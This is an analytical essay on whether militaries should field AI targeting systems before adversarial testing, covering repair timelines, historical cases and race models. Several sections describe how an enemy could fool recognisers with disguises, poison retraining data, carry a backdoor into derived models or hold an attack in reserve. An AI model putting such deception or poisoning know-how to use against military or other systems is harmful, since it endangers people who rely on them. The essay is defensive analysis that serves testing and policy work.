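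The 2026 Iran campaign provides less evidence than its size suggests, because the American totals do not show whether Iran tried to deceive Maven. Iran was still attacking American forces in November, so some of its weapons must have survived or been replaced. Tunnels, constant movement, ordinary camouflage and new production could account for this without any attack on Maven's models.

Investigators could narrow down the cause by showing the recorded imagery to analysts and to an unrelated model. If neither can find a launcher that Maven missed, the launcher was probably well hidden. If the analysts see it at once, the fault lies in Maven's model. Investigators would need more evidence to show that Iran caused the fault on purpose, such as the same odd markings on many launchers or captured plans.

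### What secrecy hides

Skylight published its attack because security researchers gain customers and reputation by finding flaws. A state that found a flaw in an enemy's targeting system would keep quiet so that the enemy did not repair it. The victim would also have reason to keep quiet, because by admitting the failure it would show other enemies what works. Public cases therefore come mainly from researchers and pranksters, whether or not states are carrying out such attacks.

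A lack of public cases should change a commander's estimate only slightly. Suppose, as an invented example, that a commander thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an enemy is attacking military AI in this way, and that such attacks would have a 20 per cent chance of becoming public. If none becomes public, the estimate should fall to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) = 44 per cent

If the attacks had a 90 per cent chance of becoming public, the same lack of public reports would reduce the probability that they had happened to 9 per cent. Officials with access to classified incident reports may have closer to a 90 per cent chance of learning about attacks, but only if units record the model's unexplained failures and somebody checks them for signs of deception.

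## Can weaknesses be repaired after fielding?

Fielding an untested system early is a reasonable gamble if the military will find and fix its faults before an enemy does much damage with them. For an AI model, somebody has to notice that the system is failing, engineers have to find the cause, retrain the model and test it again, and the military has to replace every copy in use. Until then, the enemy can keep exploiting the weakness unless units stop using the system.

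### The four intervals

Time lost before anyone notices the failure does the most harm. In the invented example used earlier, a unit loses ten soldiers a month with its old methods, six with a sound AI system and 18 with one that the enemy is fooling. Suppose the unit notices the failure after n months, goes back to its old methods, and receives a repaired system r months later. Over half a year it loses

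18n + 10r + 6(6 − n − r) = 36 + 12n + 4r

Waiting six months for tests would lose 60 lives. Fielding early therefore saves lives only if 3n + r is less than 6, where n is the number of months the weakness goes unnoticed and r is the number of months the system is switched off for repair. Each unnoticed month counts three times because it loses as many lives as three months of repair.

Troops whose system has been deceived see nothing wrong to report, so the deception could go unnoticed indefinitely unless someone spot-checks images the system left unmarked.

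The cause of a failure can be hard to find. A recogniser might miss vehicles because of dust on a lens, a change of season, a bug in the surrounding software or a deliberate disguise. Even when engineers know which pictures fool the model, they may not know why. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* (Hoffman, 2021) describes an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Engineers could not have found that rule by reading the code, because nobody had programmed it.

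**Retraining and retesting.** In the hypothetical test campaign for a vehicle recogniser, repair took four weeks and the retest took 18, about five months in total. At that pace, the unit in the example would have to notice the failure within nine days for early fielding to be worthwhile. If automated attackers cut the new search to one week, repair and retest would take three months, and the unit would have a month to notice. Both limits assume that finding the cause and updating copies take no time.

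A repair has to reach every copy of the model. A connected computer can receive a new model in minutes, but a drone at the front may be offline, and updating a classified network may require separate authorisation. Developers also build new models on top of existing ones, and Hoffman pointed out in his earlier study of cyber competition that a backdoor in the original can carry over into the new ones. The military therefore needs a record of which models came from which.

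### Why retraining is unlike patching

If an ordinary program fails to check a password, an engineer can find where the check is missing and add it. Patches sometimes break other things, but engineers can read the code to see what depends on the lines they changed. In a neural network, the same parameters contribute to many answers, so there is no faulty line to correct.

The tank classifier shows the difficulty on a small scale. It missed an altered photograph of a tank that scored −0.4. Suppose the developers train it on that photograph, adding a small multiple of each pixel's brightness to the pixel's weight until the photograph scores 0.1. The classifier uses the same weights for every other picture, so those scores move too. If brightness values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average square of a value is 1/3 and the average product of two unrelated values is 1/4. Raising one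 picture's score by 0.5 therefore raises an unrelated picture's score by about

0.5 × (1/4) / (1/3) = 0.375

A civilian lorry that used to score −0.3 now scores 0.075, and the classifier calls it a tank. The original weakness also remains, because the weights are about as large in total as before. Changes of 0.01 per pixel can still lower a score by about 1.0. Another tank photograph that used to score 0.5 now scores 0.875, and an attacker can bring it down to −0.125.

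Developers limit these side effects by mixing the altered pictures with the original training data. A neural network can also treat different pictures more separately than this classifier does. But developers can't tell from the new parameters which answers have changed, so they have to test the whole model again.

Machine-learning security specialists Ian Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot wrote in 2017 that defences were "playing a game of whack-a-mole", closing some vulnerabilities and leaving others open. Hoffman goes further, arguing that retraining can make a model more resistant to one set of deceptions but more susceptible to others. He cites game-playing programs that trained against one adaptive opponent and then proved vulnerable to a new one. He also cites Colbaugh and Glass, who argue that systems which evolve alongside an attacker get better at handling familiar threats but develop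 "hidden failure modes".

Repair can also harm ordinary performance. According to Hoffman, training a program that detects malicious network traffic on disguised examples may make it worse at spotting undisguised ones. If the attacks developers invent for training differ from the enemy's real ones, the enemy may even find the retrained model easier to fool.

Adversarial training has raised robust accuracy on small images from 47 to about 75 per cent since 2018, which could hardly have happened if every repair opened an equally large weakness. Whack-a-mole is therefore too gloomy a description of some defences, but it still fits those against adversarial patches, camouflage and prompt injection, most of which researchers have broken. Hoffman was also writing about computer networks, where attackers can probe a model constantly. He notes that autonomous weapons meet their enemies only in separate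 engagements, so an enemy has fewer chances to find the next weakness.

Retraining on battlefield data creates a further risk, because the enemy produces some of that data. An intruder on a computer network can repeat the same odd behaviour for weeks until a detector that learns from network activity accepts the behaviour as normal. An enemy could use the same trick with vehicles against an army that regularly retrains a recogniser on new drone imagery. Analysts therefore have to check new training images, which makes the repair take longer.

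### Four weapons and systems repaired in use

Militaries have often fielded equipment first and mended it later. The time this took has ranged from days to nearly two years.

| Case | First sign of failure | Repair | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark 14 torpedo | Missed attacks on 24 December 1941 | Contact exploder corrected in September 1943 | About 21 months |
| Mine-resistant vehicles | Poor off-road mobility in tests that ended in June 2008 | New suspension tested in December 2009 | About 18 months |
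| Drones in Ukraine | Recurs when Russia changes its jamming | New radio settings or software | Days or weeks each time |
| US Army command-and-control prototype | Security memo of 5 September 2025 | Complete by 3 October 2025, on Anduril's account | Four weeks or less |

The US Navy entered the Second World War without having fired a production Mark 14 torpedo at a real target. Each torpedo cost about $10,000, as much as a fighter aircraft without its engine, so the Navy avoided destroying any in tests. According to *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017), its exercise torpedoes passed under their targets as planned, and officials counted that as success. On 24 December 1941 the submarine *Sargo* fired 12 torpedoes at four targets, and all of them missed. Crews soon suspected the weapon, but the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance blamed the captains.

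Noticing the failures was quick, but finding their causes took most of the 21 months because each defect hid the next, according to a history published by the Naval Submarine League. In June 1942, submariners fired torpedoes through fishing nets and found that they ran about ten feet too deep. By then the Pacific Fleet's submarines had used more than 800. With the depth corrected, many torpedoes exploded early, and in June 1943 the Pacific Fleet ordered its submarines to disable the magnetic exploder. That exposed a fault in the contact exploder, which often failed on a perfect right-angled hit. Its design had worked in a 33.5-knot torpedo, but at 46.3 knots the force of impact nearly doubled and bent the pins that guided the firing mechanism. NavWeaps, a naval reference site, dates the final correction to September 1943.

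The Navy's engineers had missed most of the depth error because their test equipment shared it. The torpedo measured its depth from water pressure, which fell at its sensor as water rushed past. The recorder in the test torpedo sat at a point where the pressure fell by almost the same amount, so it gave almost the same wrong reading. An AI developer can repeat this mistake by checking a recogniser against labels from another model trained on the same pictures.

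Crews also made the evidence less reliable. Cox describes how some captains disabled the magnetic exploder without permission, then exaggerated the size of their targets to explain why they had used so many torpedoes. Operators who quietly work around a faulty AI system would leave its developers with equally misleading records. Updating was also uneven, with submarines in the south-west Pacific keeping the magnetic exploder until December 1943, or until March 1944 according to another Naval Submarine League article.

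Japan did not cause the torpedo's faults, and they did not return once the Navy had fixed them. But an enemy who is deceiving an AI recognition system can respond to each repair with a new disguise, so repairing AI could take longer than the 21 months the torpedo took.

The Pentagon ordered thousands of heavily armoured, mine-resistant vehicles for Iraq before operational testing began, as Michael Sullivan of GAO told Congress in *Defense Acquisitions* (2009). The test office's account in the Department of Defense's *Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) Vehicles* describes "minimal testing" before the Pentagon bought and fielded them, which left little chance to improve the design. But testers began blasting sample vehicles in March 2007, and the results guided later orders. The Pentagon checked early that the vehicles could survive the attack they were built for, and postponed much of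 the work on reliability and mobility. Supporters of testing AI against attack before fielding are asking for a similar early check.

The postponed tests mattered. By July 2008 the vehicles had been in 78 accidents, of which 43 involved rollovers and five were fatal (Miles (2008), in *Officials Strive to Reduce Preventable MRAP Accidents*). Designers had known from the start that the vehicles could tip over because of their high bodies, and the military relied on driver training and speed limits while engineers looked for improvements. The U.S. Marine Corps reported that axles bent and springs broke on Afghanistan's rougher terrain. Oshkosh Defense (2009) announced contracts that July to fit a new suspension to more than 500 vehicles at a workshop in Kuwait. After tests in December, the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, judged the Cougar model mobile enough for Afghanistan.

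Other repairs took longer. A seat upgrade that DOT&E recommended in 2010 was still under way in 2015. Power-assisted doors jammed in later live fire tests, so DOT&E asked for another repair and another test.

GAO judged that fielding the vehicles early was still right because they protected crews and used proven technology. Getting a usable force of them took 33 months from the first urgent request, but 21 of those months passed before the Pentagon placed its first order, so testing cannot explain that part of the delay. The case supports fielding an AI system with a known weakness that its users can avoid. It offers less support for fielding one whose weaknesses nobody has looked for, since drivers can slow down on a soft road to avoid tipping over only if they know the vehicle has that weakness.

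Makers of small drones used in Ukraine have worked much faster. When Russian jamming breaks the link to a drone, the pilot sees the picture disappear and can tell the maker the same day. The maker changes the radio frequencies or the control software, and pilots try the new version in combat with little of the formal testing that an American programme would require. Chris Manning, the Army research official, described product cycles of days and weeks in recent wars. Some makers have also added software that keeps a target in view and steers the drone over the last stretch without a radio link.

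The enemy adapts as well. Russia took about six weeks to make Excalibur shells largely ineffective. If an enemy needs six weeks to defeat each new version of a system and a repair takes two, the system works for 6 / (6 + 2), or 75 per cent, of the time. A vehicle recogniser that needs 13 weeks of retraining and retesting would work for only 6 / (6 + 13), or 32 per cent. Ukraine's experience therefore applies to AI only where failures are as obvious and developers can make and check a new model as quickly. A failure that leads to a strike on the wrong building also does much more harm than the loss of a drone.

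The U.S. Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) combines data from many military systems into one picture of the battle. On 18 July 2025 the Army announced that it had awarded the prototype to a team led by the defence company Anduril (*Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award*, 2025). Seven weeks later Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote that it should be treated as "very high risk".

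Any authorised user could open every application and all the data in the Army's NGC2 prototype, which kept no log of what users did, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025). The Army had not assessed the security of some outside companies' applications, one of which had 25 serious flaws in its code. Chiulli blamed what seemed to be "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without oversight, as quoted in Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

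By 3 October Anduril was saying that it had addressed the concerns, according to BNN Bloomberg. The Army said only that it had mitigated several of the risks, as Pomerleau reported. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, offered a partial explanation, saying that the company had turned on features its software already had but the first prototype lacked, according to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025). A recogniser that fails to identify disguised objects has no such feature to turn on.

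An official reviewing the prototype found these faults before it reached most of the Army, so the case also shows the value of checking before fielding. Field use revealed different problems. In July 2026, hardware overheated and connections failed during a desert exercise built around NGC2 and involving about 10,000 soldiers. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) reports that some soldiers cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water.

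Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) describes how monitoring software also spotted an application behaving oddly and automatically isolated it. Such monitoring is useful against break-ins, but it would probably not detect that a recogniser had been deceived, because the recogniser would still run its usual code and return a normal-looking label.

### Containing a weakness that retraining cannot remove

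Some engineers reply that a model doesn't have to be repaired if the system around it can limit the damage. Antivirus companies already work this way. Hoffman reports that they generally don't see attacks on their models as a major threat, because each model has a limited role alongside other tools. A malicious file that fools the model must still do its harmful work, and another tool can catch it by running it in an isolated test environment. Similarly, an armoured vehicle painted to fool a model still has to move, and its engine still gives off heat, so other sensors could detect it.

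Human reviewers are good at catching false targets if they see the original image and have time to study it. They won't catch a target the model missed unless someone also searches the imagery marked as empty.

Using several kinds of sensor helps more, but how much depends on how the system combines them. Suppose that a camera and a heat sensor each detect 90 per cent of missile launchers and mistake 1 per cent of lorries for launchers, and that their errors are independent. The system can report a launcher when either sensor does, or only when both do. The table gives the share of launchers and of lorries that the system would report as launchers under each rule.

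| What the sensors face | Either sensor is enough | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary launcher | 99% | 81% |
| Launcher that the camera cannot recognise | 90% | 0% |
| Ordinary lorry | 2% | 0.01% |
| Lorry that the camera always takes for a launcher | 100% | 1% |

Accepting a detection from either sensor makes launchers harder to hide but decoys more effective, while requiring both sensors to agree does the reverse. A military could use the looser rule to decide where analysts should look and the stricter one to suggest targets. Neither rule helps if a single net blocks both light and heat. Adding a second model that uses the same camera gives weaker protection than adding a second sensor, because differently trained models can learn the same false clue.

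Developers can also restrict what a model may learn. Microsoft's antivirus service includes three models that count only signs of malice, so an attacker cannot disguise a file by adding harmless material to it. A recogniser built this way would ignore painted patterns that resemble a civilian lorry, but a crew could still cover the parts that identify their vehicle as a launcher. Hoffman notes that such models are less accurate overall.

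Once analysts identify a particular disguise, a simple rule that flags it can protect every unit while developers retrain the model. Hoffman describes the equivalent for computer networks, where defenders share a malicious program's signature instead of retraining each defence. The protection is temporary because the enemy can evade the rule by changing the disguise.

Limits on use are the most dependable way to contain a weakness. While waiting for better exploders, submarine captains aimed their torpedoes to strike at an angle, which reduced the number of duds. Rollovers of mine-resistant vehicles fell from ten in April 2008 to three in June as the military promoted safer driving, though the numbers are too small to show that training was the reason. Both measures required people to know about the fault. Other limits work even when nobody knows about it, such as a staged release that keeps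 a model away from target selection. If an air defence battery may fire only two missiles before a person checks the results, decoys can draw at most two missiles before that check. But in a mass attack, the same limit could make the battery fire too slowly to survive.

### An attack saved for the decisive day

Learning from use depends on failures that somebody can study. An enemy who finds a weakness and saves it provides none. Suppose a commander thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the enemy has such an attack and would hold it back until a major offensive. A quiet year is equally likely whether the attack exists or not, so after that year the estimate should be

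(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1) = 30 per cent

The figure would stay the same after ten years without an adversarial attack. Meanwhile, the system would build up an excellent record against dust, rain and ordinary camouflage, and commanders would probably rely on it more.

All four intervals begin on the day the enemy finally uses the attack. Even if the repair took only a month, it would come too late for a battle that lasts a week. States have good reason to prepare attacks in advance. Hoffman argues that attackers may need to enter an opponent's networks long before an operation, to find a flaw in a model or to plant one while developers are still building it.

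Frequent updates make an attack that an enemy has saved for later less dependable, because retraining changes a model in ways that neither side can predict. Suppose, using invented figures, that each update has a 30 per cent chance of spoiling the attack and the military updates its model four times a year. The attack then has a 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent, chance of surviving the year. But an enemy with ten attacks that survive or fail independently has a 94 per cent chance of keeping at least one. The enemy may not know which one still works, though it could try several when it attacks.

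A red team can look for weaknesses that a patient enemy may be holding in reserve, and exploit them in exercises to reveal how the system fails. Those exercises should include the hours after the deception succeeds, so that troops practise recognising that the system is wrong and fighting without it. This practice can help them limit their losses while engineers work on the repair.

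## Does competition force militaries to cut testing?

Whether competition forces both sides to cut testing depends on how much a lead is worth and how much harm a military suffers when its own untested system fails. Supporters of early fielding argue that a military has no time to test when its rival is rushing.

### A race between two militaries

Suppose two militaries are developing the same kind of AI system, and each must choose between testing it against attack and rushing it into service. Fielding first is worth 10 points, fielding at the same time as the rival is worth 5, and fielding second is worth nothing. A military that rushes also loses L points on average, because an untested system may break down or an enemy may fool it. The table shows one military's score.

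| | Rival tests | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **It tests** | 5 | 0 |
| **It rushes** | 10 − L | 5 − L |

Rushing moves a military from level with its rival to first if the rival tests, and from second to level if the rival also rushes. Either way, the military gains 5 points and loses L, so both militaries rush if L is below 5 and both test if L is above 5.

Suppose L is 3. Both militaries rush and get 2 points each, although they would have got 5 each if both had tested. Neither can do better by testing alone, because a military that tests while its rival rushes gets nothing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It is a strong argument that competition can force militaries to cut testing, because it doesn't require either side to be reckless.

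If L is 6, the same competition has no such effect, because a military that rushed against a testing rival would get 4 points instead of 5. The argument therefore depends on the value of L, which officials can only guess before testing. If they believe L is 3 when it is really 6, both sides rush and each ends up with −1. A military that skips attack tests because it expects small losses also gives up its best way of checking that guess.

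The rival's skill affects L too. Fog does the same damage whoever the rival is, but a rival with a good red team finds more weaknesses and exploits them better. A stronger rival therefore makes it more dangerous both to fall behind and to field an untested system.

Some failures harm both sides. For example, an AI system that wrongly reports an incoming attack could start a war that neither government wanted. Suppose each military's decision to rush also takes 2 points from its rival. With L at 3, both still rush, because neither can prevent the damage the other causes, and each now ends up with 0 points.

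### What fuller models add

The academic models mainly address shared disasters. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

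A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose n teams compete and none knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε/n to its risk of causing a disaster, because the team would have won one time in n anyway. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the added risk:

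s × e / µ = 1/n, so s = µ / (e × n)

If there are two teams, enmity is at its maximum and µ is 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. The table shows results from the model's formulas for other cases, with µ still at 1.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
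| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, disaster is more likely when there are more teams and more enmity between them. Less obviously, it is also more likely when teams know about each other's progress. Two teams that know they are nearly level cut safety to get ahead, though a team that knows it has a long lead can be careful. These results depend on two strong assumptions: the fastest team takes the whole prize, and every gain in safety reduces speed by an equal amount.

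In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses its safety level only once. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), two states learn as they compete. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version of the technology it can build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. A state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, waits until it catches up. A very hostile state that is closer behind risks using a version it does not understand. The shared risk therefore falls if that state catches up.

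That gamble makes sense in the model only because Stafford and colleagues assume that one success decides the competition and that a less advanced version has a fair chance of achieving it. They also assume that both states would rather lose than suffer the disaster. Under these assumptions, greater hostility never reduces the risk.

They also find that making a technology safer can make disaster more likely, because states become more willing to use it. In the two-player game, both militaries test and get 5 points each when L is 6. If engineers make the untested system somewhat more robust and L falls to 4, both rush and get 1 point each. A partly successful defence against adversarial inputs could therefore leave both sides worse off if officials treated it as a reason to skip testing.

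In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies, though they think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, and disaster becomes possible when the leading company gets ahead of that research. The companies race if the risk is low and hold back if it is high. In between, either outcome can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

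Holding back together benefits the companies only if the danger of racing outweighs the growth they give up. If racing would raise both companies' profits by 10 per cent a year and the safe pace would raise them by 6 per cent, racing must carry an effective disaster risk above 4 per cent a year for restraint to benefit them. The companies in the model count only their own lost profits. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, restraint would be easier to sustain.

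All three models assume a disaster that hurts every competitor. A false alarm that starts a war fits this assumption better than a vehicle painted to fool a target recogniser. When an enemy fools a recogniser, the recogniser's owner suffers most of the military harm, and the enemy benefits. The owner therefore has a selfish reason to test, but its rival has no reason to help.

### Whether it pays to be first

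Militaries have less reason to rush when a lead is worth less. If fielding first were worth 7 points, fielding together 5 and fielding second 3, a military would gain only 2 points by rushing, and both would test even if L were 3.

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that leads in AI are brief because the competition has no finish line and knowledge leaks. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model designed to reason at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some military leads last, such as the decades-long American lead in stealth aircraft. They attribute those leads to factories, capital and manufacturing skills that are harder to copy than software.

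Even a brief lead matters if a war happens during it. If the chance of war is 3 per cent a year, a four-month lead has about a 1 per cent chance of coinciding with the start of a war, though it might also deter an attack. For a country already at war, the lead is useful from the first day. The case for rushing is therefore much stronger for Ukraine than for a military at peace.

A lead may also fail to bring victory. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a contest over superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and gives the leader's chance of winning when both sides hold back as

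1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

Here Δ is the size of the lead, σ is the uncertainty about the technology, and e is the mathematical constant 2.718. If the lead equals the uncertainty, the leader wins 73 per cent of the time. If the lead is a quarter of the uncertainty, the leader wins 56 per cent of the time. The formula is an assumption rather than a finding from real wars, but it shows why a small lead is less valuable when the technology is uncertain.

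How well a military uses AI may matter more than how early it adopts the technology. CNAS (2020) concluded that technology alone rarely gives a decisive advantage and needs the right organisation, training and ideas about how to fight. Bresnick, in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, doubts whether China's armed forces have enough people with the technical skills, and thinks their centralised command could limit what they gain from AI that supports decisions. This supports Kane and Chaudhry's preference for broad use over early access, though competent use also includes knowing how a model fails.

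### Cutting safety without an arms race

Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, argues that military competition in AI is dangerous even though it isn't an arms race. Under the definition he uses, military spending in an arms race grows by more than 10 per cent a year. By one estimate, the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. That estimate is six years old, but Scharre's main point does not depend on it. He fears that militaries will cut tests because they believe they are in a race, and he advises governments not to call the competition a race.

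Militaries also cut tests for reasons unrelated to rivals. Developers of the V-22 Osprey ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition that later caused a crash, and the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline. An official who blames China for a shortened test may likewise be responding to a budget deadline. A slow programme does not guarantee thorough testing either. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from conception to its first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

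Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, argues in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018) that superiority is not the same as security, because a stronger military can deter attacks but not prevent accidents. New technologies also spread quickly to countries that may spend less on safety, and accidents there can harm everyone. Danzig therefore wants the United States to help its opponents keep control of their systems.

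That advice is hard to follow for adversarial inputs. A navy might want its rival's recogniser to miss its submarines in wartime, but it would not want the same recogniser to report an attack that isn't happening. If the navy helps fix the system, it may lose a way of hiding, but keeping the weakness secret means accepting a greater risk of accidental war.

### Evidence on Chinese and Russian testing

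Sam Bresnick told Lawfare that many Americans worry China will cut corners on testing to catch up. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Bresnick read 130 Chinese-language journal articles published between 2020 and 2022 to find out what Chinese specialists thought. He concentrated on 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. Twenty of those came from people affiliated with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and 16 from the defence industry.

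Their concerns closely resemble American ones. They warn that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial inputs and that an enemy could contaminate training data. They complain that China lacks standards for testing intelligent weapons, that tests are expensive, and that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every possible situation. Some want developers to test each drone alone and then in a swarm. China has not fought a war for more than four decades, so it has little combat data for training its systems.

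The articles show that distrust of untested AI isn't confined to the West, but they are not evidence of what the PLA does. Bresnick cautions that some of the writers have no access to secret programmes, that censorship may have removed some views, and that he cannot tell how much influence the writers have. Most of the Chinese writers think the United States is ahead, while some American experts think China is, which could encourage both sides to rush.

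Procurement records provide evidence of China's pace. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Many gave suppliers only three to six months, while the invented test campaign for a vehicle recogniser took 46 weeks. But most of the contracts were small and probably for prototypes, and none was for a major weapon system. Probasco and colleagues could not tell how the products performed in tests or whether units adopted them. It would be sensible to build a prototype quickly and then test it carefully, but the requests do not show whether careful testing followed.

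The PLA's official newspaper, *PLA Daily*, has called for both caution and speed. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, reviewed more than 370 of its articles and found that the writers expect large advantages from AI but acknowledge that it can malfunction or be manipulated by an enemy. An article on New Year's Eve 2024 insisted that AI must remain a tool guided by human judgement, according to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). The newspaper has often said that human commanders keep the final authority, though Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that this promise can last.

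Liu reports in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* that *PLA Daily* urged the PLA to integrate AI faster after the United States used AI in Iran. The race models predict this kind of reaction. The campaign strengthened the case in China for adopting AI quickly, even though it had revealed little about how well the AI resists deception.

Much less public evidence exists about Russia. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI predicted that Russia and China would probably field AI systems after less rigorous testing than comparable American ones. Scharre agrees that both countries care less about safety. He notes that Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents than American ones, but submarine accidents are only indirect evidence about AI.

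Russia has also tried out unfinished systems in combat. It sent the Uran-9, a remotely controlled armoured vehicle, to Syria, where operators repeatedly lost contact with it. Russian military researchers discussed the faults openly in 2018. In Ukraine, both sides have used drones that can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission, according to Arbel and Tokson. These cases suggest that Russia, like Ukraine, accepts early failures in wartime. They do not show whether Russian red teams attack the drones' software before the drones reach the front.

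### Agreements to test

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, calls for appropriate and rigorous testing throughout a system's life. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. It isn't legally binding, provides for no inspections and leaves each state to decide what testing is appropriate, so a state could endorse it without doing any additional testing against adversarial attacks.

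A separate series of summits, REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), began in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed the first summit's call for responsible use of military AI. The organisers had not invited Russia. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, a similar number endorsed a more detailed plan, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present endorsed the final text, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

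More modest steps, called confidence-building measures, may be easier. These exchanges reduce suspicion without limiting anyone's weapons, such as notifying a rival before a large exercise. Bresnick suggests that the United States and China discuss standards for testing military AI, though he thinks binding agreements are unlikely for now. The two countries' first official talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, revealed tensions but kept a channel for discussion open.

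A stronger state could also offer something in return for restraint. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. Such a pact can last without outside enforcement only in some circumstances. Test methods would be awkward to share, because a red team's best techniques for breaking its own recogniser may also work against other countries' recognisers.

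### Whether a rival could verify the tests

A promise to keep testing does not by itself change the two-player game. With L at 3, a military that breaks its promise while its rival keeps testing gets 7 points instead of 5. The promise can hold if the militaries play repeatedly, once for each new generation of systems, and punish cheating.

Suppose both test until one discovers that the other has rushed, after which both rush for good. Each round counts 80 per cent as much as the one before it. A cheat gets 7 points a round for the k rounds before discovery and 2 points a round afterwards, so its average score, weighted in this way, is

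7 × (1 − 0.8^k) + 2 × 0.8^k

Honest testing scores 5. If cheating takes four rounds to discover, it scores 4.95, so honest testing is better. If it takes five, cheating scores 5.36 and the promise no longer holds. Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar conclusion about companies, finding that restraint is harder to sustain the longer a company can hide its progress.

Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether a military has tested its software. A government could show inspectors its test reports, but the reports would also reveal where the system is weak. Even a list of successful tests can help an enemy. Suppose an enemy has ten disguises, and the developers have fixed the recognition system's weakness to seven of them. If the enemy picks a disguise at random, it has a 30 per cent chance of fooling the system. If the government publishes the seven it has fixed, the enemy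 can pick one of the other three and be sure of success.

Scharre suggests that governments disclose their test procedures but keep technical details secret. They could publish the size of their red teams, the broad types of attack those teams try, and who has the power to delay a system. They could also send what he calls costly signals, such as paying for test ranges, which are harder to fake than a statement of principles. The United States has recently sent the opposite signal by cutting its test office's staff and removing the office's public reports.

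Cryptography could help a little by letting a government prove later that it had not altered a test report. The government would first publish only a digital fingerprint of the report, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. It would release the report itself years later, once the system was out of service. But the fingerprint would not prove that the tests were honest, and the delay might be too long to deter cheating.

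Rival experts could also test the same unclassified model and compare results without exposing a weapon. This would show whether each side knows how to test, but not whether it had tested the model it fielded, which developers might have retrained just before deployment. Verification can therefore provide some evidence that a military can test, but much less evidence that a particular system passed.

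### Testing without an agreement

Scharre wants the United States to improve its own testing whatever its rivals do, and he thinks systems that work as intended are a strength in the long run. Some of the Chinese writers similarly warn that soldiers may refuse to use AI they do not trust. If the expected loss from an untested system is large enough, a military should test even when its rival rushes to deploy.

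Faster testing can have the same effect when the loss is smaller. Suppose a military that tests has a chance q of being ready as soon as one that rushes. Rushing then gains an average of 5 × (1 − q) points, whatever the rival does. With L at 3, rushing leaves a military worse off than testing once q is above 40 per cent. A military can raise q by hiring testers, arranging early access to models and automating the search for attacks. It can do this by itself, without the trust in its rival that a treaty requires.

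Preparing tests in advance works best for language models, where a rival that skipped a well-prepared search for attacks would gain only about a week. A military whose vehicle recogniser needs months of physical trials would still fall behind a rival that skipped them. Staged fielding would help only partly, because a rival willing to let an untested recogniser suggest targets would keep its lead in that use until the trials ended or its own recogniser failed.

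The argument also assumes that the people who choose a system's testing schedule care about its losses in battle. The leaders of the Pentagon's pace-setting projects, who have to report on deployment speed, may have changed jobs before a war exposes a weakness. They may personally lose almost nothing by rushing, even if L is large for the troops. An agreement with China would not change that, but the Pentagon could change it by judging project leaders on attack-test results as well as speed.
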